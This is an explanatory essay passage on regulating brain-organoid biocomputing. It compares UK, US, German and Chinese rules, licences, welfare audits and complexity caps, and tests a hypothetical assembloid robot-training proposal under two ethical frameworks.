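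The Asilomar Conference report calls for continuous monitoring because, in the debate over editing the genes of human embryos, several organisations produced overlapping advice and then most of them moved on. One of the conference's working groups pointed out that nobody knows how much organoid research is under way, because there is no central record.

Participants proposed comparing organoids with simple animals, tracking signs such as sustained rhythms and responses to stimuli, and deciding which combinations of size, complexity and function should make ethical review compulsory. Using combinations is sensible because tissue can have as many neurons as a bee's brain without being organised like one.

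Participants at the meeting discussed biological computers without settling the ethical questions. They asked whether donors should give separate consent, what moral status a hybrid of organoid and machine might have, and how to think about making and destroying neural tissue purely for computation. They considered these questions largely theoretical, but still wanted whoever oversees the field to prepare for them.

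Most of the working groups preferred light-touch guidance to binding regulation. Journals could ask for proof of ethical review, and funders could make compliance a condition of a grant. The report proposes spending an initial two to three years producing working guidelines and a system for monitoring the field. A culture in a CL1 lasts up to six months, so a company could use six generations of cultures before a three-year process ended.

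### Which rules bind a private company?

The table shows how far the main rules would apply to a company that takes no public money, makes stem cells from its own volunteers and publishes nothing.

| Rule or proposal | Would it bind the company? | Would it protect the culture? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Human Tissue Act | Yes, while the company stores the donors' original cells | No |
| UK law on animal experiments | Yes, if it uses protected animals | No, unless Parliament extends the law |
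| US conditions on federal research money | No | No |
| German law on embryonic stem cells | Only if it uses embryonic cells | No |
| Chinese organoid guidelines | Doubtful, since they are guidelines | Partly, through monitoring for signs of consciousness |
| International stem cell guidelines | No, unless a partner insists on them | Hardly, since organoids in a dish need only a report |
| The Nuffield Council's project log | No | Indirectly, by showing what tissue exists |

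Real companies are less isolated. Cortical Labs has received a government grant, publishes in scientific journals and works with a university in Singapore, so a funder, an editor or a partner could ask it to meet standards. But this influence would shrink as the company grew, because a firm with enough paying customers doesn't need grants or journal articles. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that private research may have no established ethics review, and wants its guidance to be useful to companies too.

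The supplier of the cells may have more influence than any of these. A tissue bank can refuse to provide a stem cell line unless the buyer accepts limits on its use, and a court can enforce that contract without a new law. But the contract wouldn't bind a company that makes its own stem cells, which is quite easy to do with commercial kits.

Smirnova and colleagues, who set out the programme of organoid intelligence in 2023, proposed "embedded ethics", in which ethicists and members of the public work with the scientists from the beginning and help shape the research. An embedded ethicist, like the one who attends Hartung's laboratory meetings, can question a plan to add pain receptors while it is still being drafted. An outside committee might not hear of the plan until a year later, when changing it would be expensive.

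An ethicist employed by a company could object more easily if she could report to an independent committee without the company's permission, and if the company had to give written reasons for rejecting her advice. Embedded ethics also works only for the company's own projects, because ethicists couldn't work alongside every customer who rents a culture over the internet.

### Licences, audits and limits on complexity

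A sales licence would cover what the rules on research leave out, because it would apply regardless of how the company was funded or whether the customer was doing science or playing a game. A company would need permission to sell or rent out neural cultures. The regulator could set conditions on the types of tissue and signals, and withdraw the licence if the company broke those conditions.

If the licence covered only the sale, the regulator would lose control of the machine once it left the warehouse, so the owner would need a licence too, much as a dealer and a buyer may both need one for a gun. Renting raises a different problem, because a customer in London can use neurons in Melbourne. The country where the cells are would have to do most of the regulating, and a company could move to a country with weaker rules. For now, regulators could inspect all of Cortical Labs' rental machines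 by visiting two sites.

A welfare audit would let an outsider check which signals the company's cultures received, how often staff fed them, how they died and whether anyone had ignored an unusual result, but not whether the cultures were suffering. A clean audit might therefore mislead customers into thinking the cultures were faring well when nobody knew how to assess that. Audits would become much more useful if scientists agreed on a test of welfare, such as the trade-off between noise and dopamine. Until then, it would be more honest to call them procedural audits.

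A cap on complexity avoids this problem because an inspector would only have to check whether the company had built something above the limit, not whether it had feelings. The cap could forbid commercial computing with tissue that contains a working brainstem, or that joins certain regions together, until an independent committee has approved it. This would be better than limiting the number of neurons, which is a poor guide to how the tissue works.

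Any such limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and companies would build right up to it. It could also hold back medicine if it applied to everyone, since researchers who study brain diseases often need tissue that resembles a brain as closely as possible. A regulator could let them exceed the limit after a review. A company that wanted faster robots would have a weaker claim to an exception, because nobody's health depends on them. Of the three measures, the cap requires the least knowledge of what cultures feel, so it could come first.

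### One proposal under two frameworks

Suppose a British firm has 100 machines with flat cultures. It wants to replace each culture with an assembloid that joins three organoids, modelled on the cortex, the thalamus and a part of the midbrain that releases dopamine. The tissue will control a simulated warehouse robot in a closed loop for a year. Mistakes will trigger bursts of electrical noise, as in DishBrain. The firm hopes the tissue will learn from fewer attempts than software does.

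The Asilomar Conference report gives several reasons for thinking that current organoids are unlikely to be conscious. They lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many scientists consider essential for consciousness in mammals. They have no senses, no means of acting on the world and no internal environment to regulate. The firm's design might supply the connections, and the simulated robot would provide a crude substitute for senses and action. Only the lack of an internal environment would still fully apply. The new tissue might well feel nothing, but the firm couldn't rely on the report's reasons to conclude that.

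Under Koplin and Savulescu's framework, the reviewer first considers the stage of development. If the assembloids resemble the brain of a fetus at 16 weeks, they are below the limit, so the firm may treat them as ordinary human tissue, install all 100 and keep the noise. The reviewer might ask for some screening because of the closed loop, but the six conditions don't apply.

After eight months, some of the assembloids resemble the brain of a 21-week fetus, so the conditions now apply. Training robots more quickly has some value, but software can already train them, though in more attempts, so the firm probably fails the condition about using material that feels nothing. It would also struggle to explain why it needs 100 assembloids, or why it hasn't tried a gentler signal than noise. It must stop unless it can show that the work is important and that silicon can't do it.

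A firm that knew this would replace its tissue every seven months. The framework would in effect set a maximum age, much as the fourteen-day limit does for embryos. Such a limit is easy to understand and enforce if everyone agrees on how to measure age.

Under the Nuffield Council on Bioethics's approach, the review happens earlier. The firm logs its change of plan before carrying it out. Because the new tissue is more complex and interacts with its surroundings through a computer, a committee examines the proposal closely, even though the assembloids are far short of 20 weeks. The Council leaves how the committee should decide to future guidance. A committee could therefore follow the recommendations by allowing ten assembloids for three months, banning the noise and requiring tests before the firm could add more, or by reading the firm's assurances and approving all 100.

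Koplin and Savulescu's framework is more definite but may apply too late. If three connected regions could feel something at 16 weeks, the firm would have spent months training them with noise before anyone had to object. Under the Council's approach, the firm would face the question in time but have no guidance on how to answer it. The two would work better together, with the Council's features used to decide when a review starts and the six conditions used to decide what the firm may do. The firm could then run a small trial without noise, but before replacing the other cultures it would have to show that the tissue did something important that silicon couldn't.

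The firm could currently ignore both frameworks without breaking the law. If it had consent for the original cells and stored them properly, no British law on tissue or animals would stop it from installing all 100 assembloids.

### Does the debate about consciousness distract from nearer problems?

Harris and colleagues reasonably object that the debate over organoid consciousness takes attention away from more immediate ethical problems. Some living donors don't know how companies use their cells. Scientists transplant human organoids into rats and mice, which can certainly suffer. A committee has less time for these problems if it spends its meetings discussing whether a flat cell culture is conscious.

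*Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* makes a similar complaint about "ethical red herrings", such as the fear that an organoid might share its donor's personality. Speculation can waste time, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that some scientists also worry that exaggerated claims could provoke a public backlash and lead to rules so broad that they obstruct other organoid research. Patient advocates at Asilomar, some of them speaking for families affected by severe autism or Alzheimer's disease, made clear that they didn't want the research to slow down.

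This objection is strong against burdensome precautions. For example, banning organoids would be a very bad choice at present if it delayed a treatment for dementia, because the ban would almost certainly harm patients and would be very unlikely to benefit the organoids.

The argument for precaution doesn't require drastic measures. Many of the measures that would help a possibly sentient culture would also help with more immediate problems, so they don't force a choice between the culture's interests and the donor's. A register of projects would let donors find out which companies use their cells and let regulators see who is transplanting organoids into animals. Accurate descriptions of the tissue would protect patients from false hope and customers from false impressions.

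A cap on complexity is different because its only purpose would be to protect the culture. But it would restrict very little now, since no company is known to sell tissue that would exceed it. The working group that complained about red herrings also recommends preparing for future developments. The reasonable compromise is to keep precautions modest for the flat cultures in use today and to have a committee ready before anyone connects a working brainstem to a computer.
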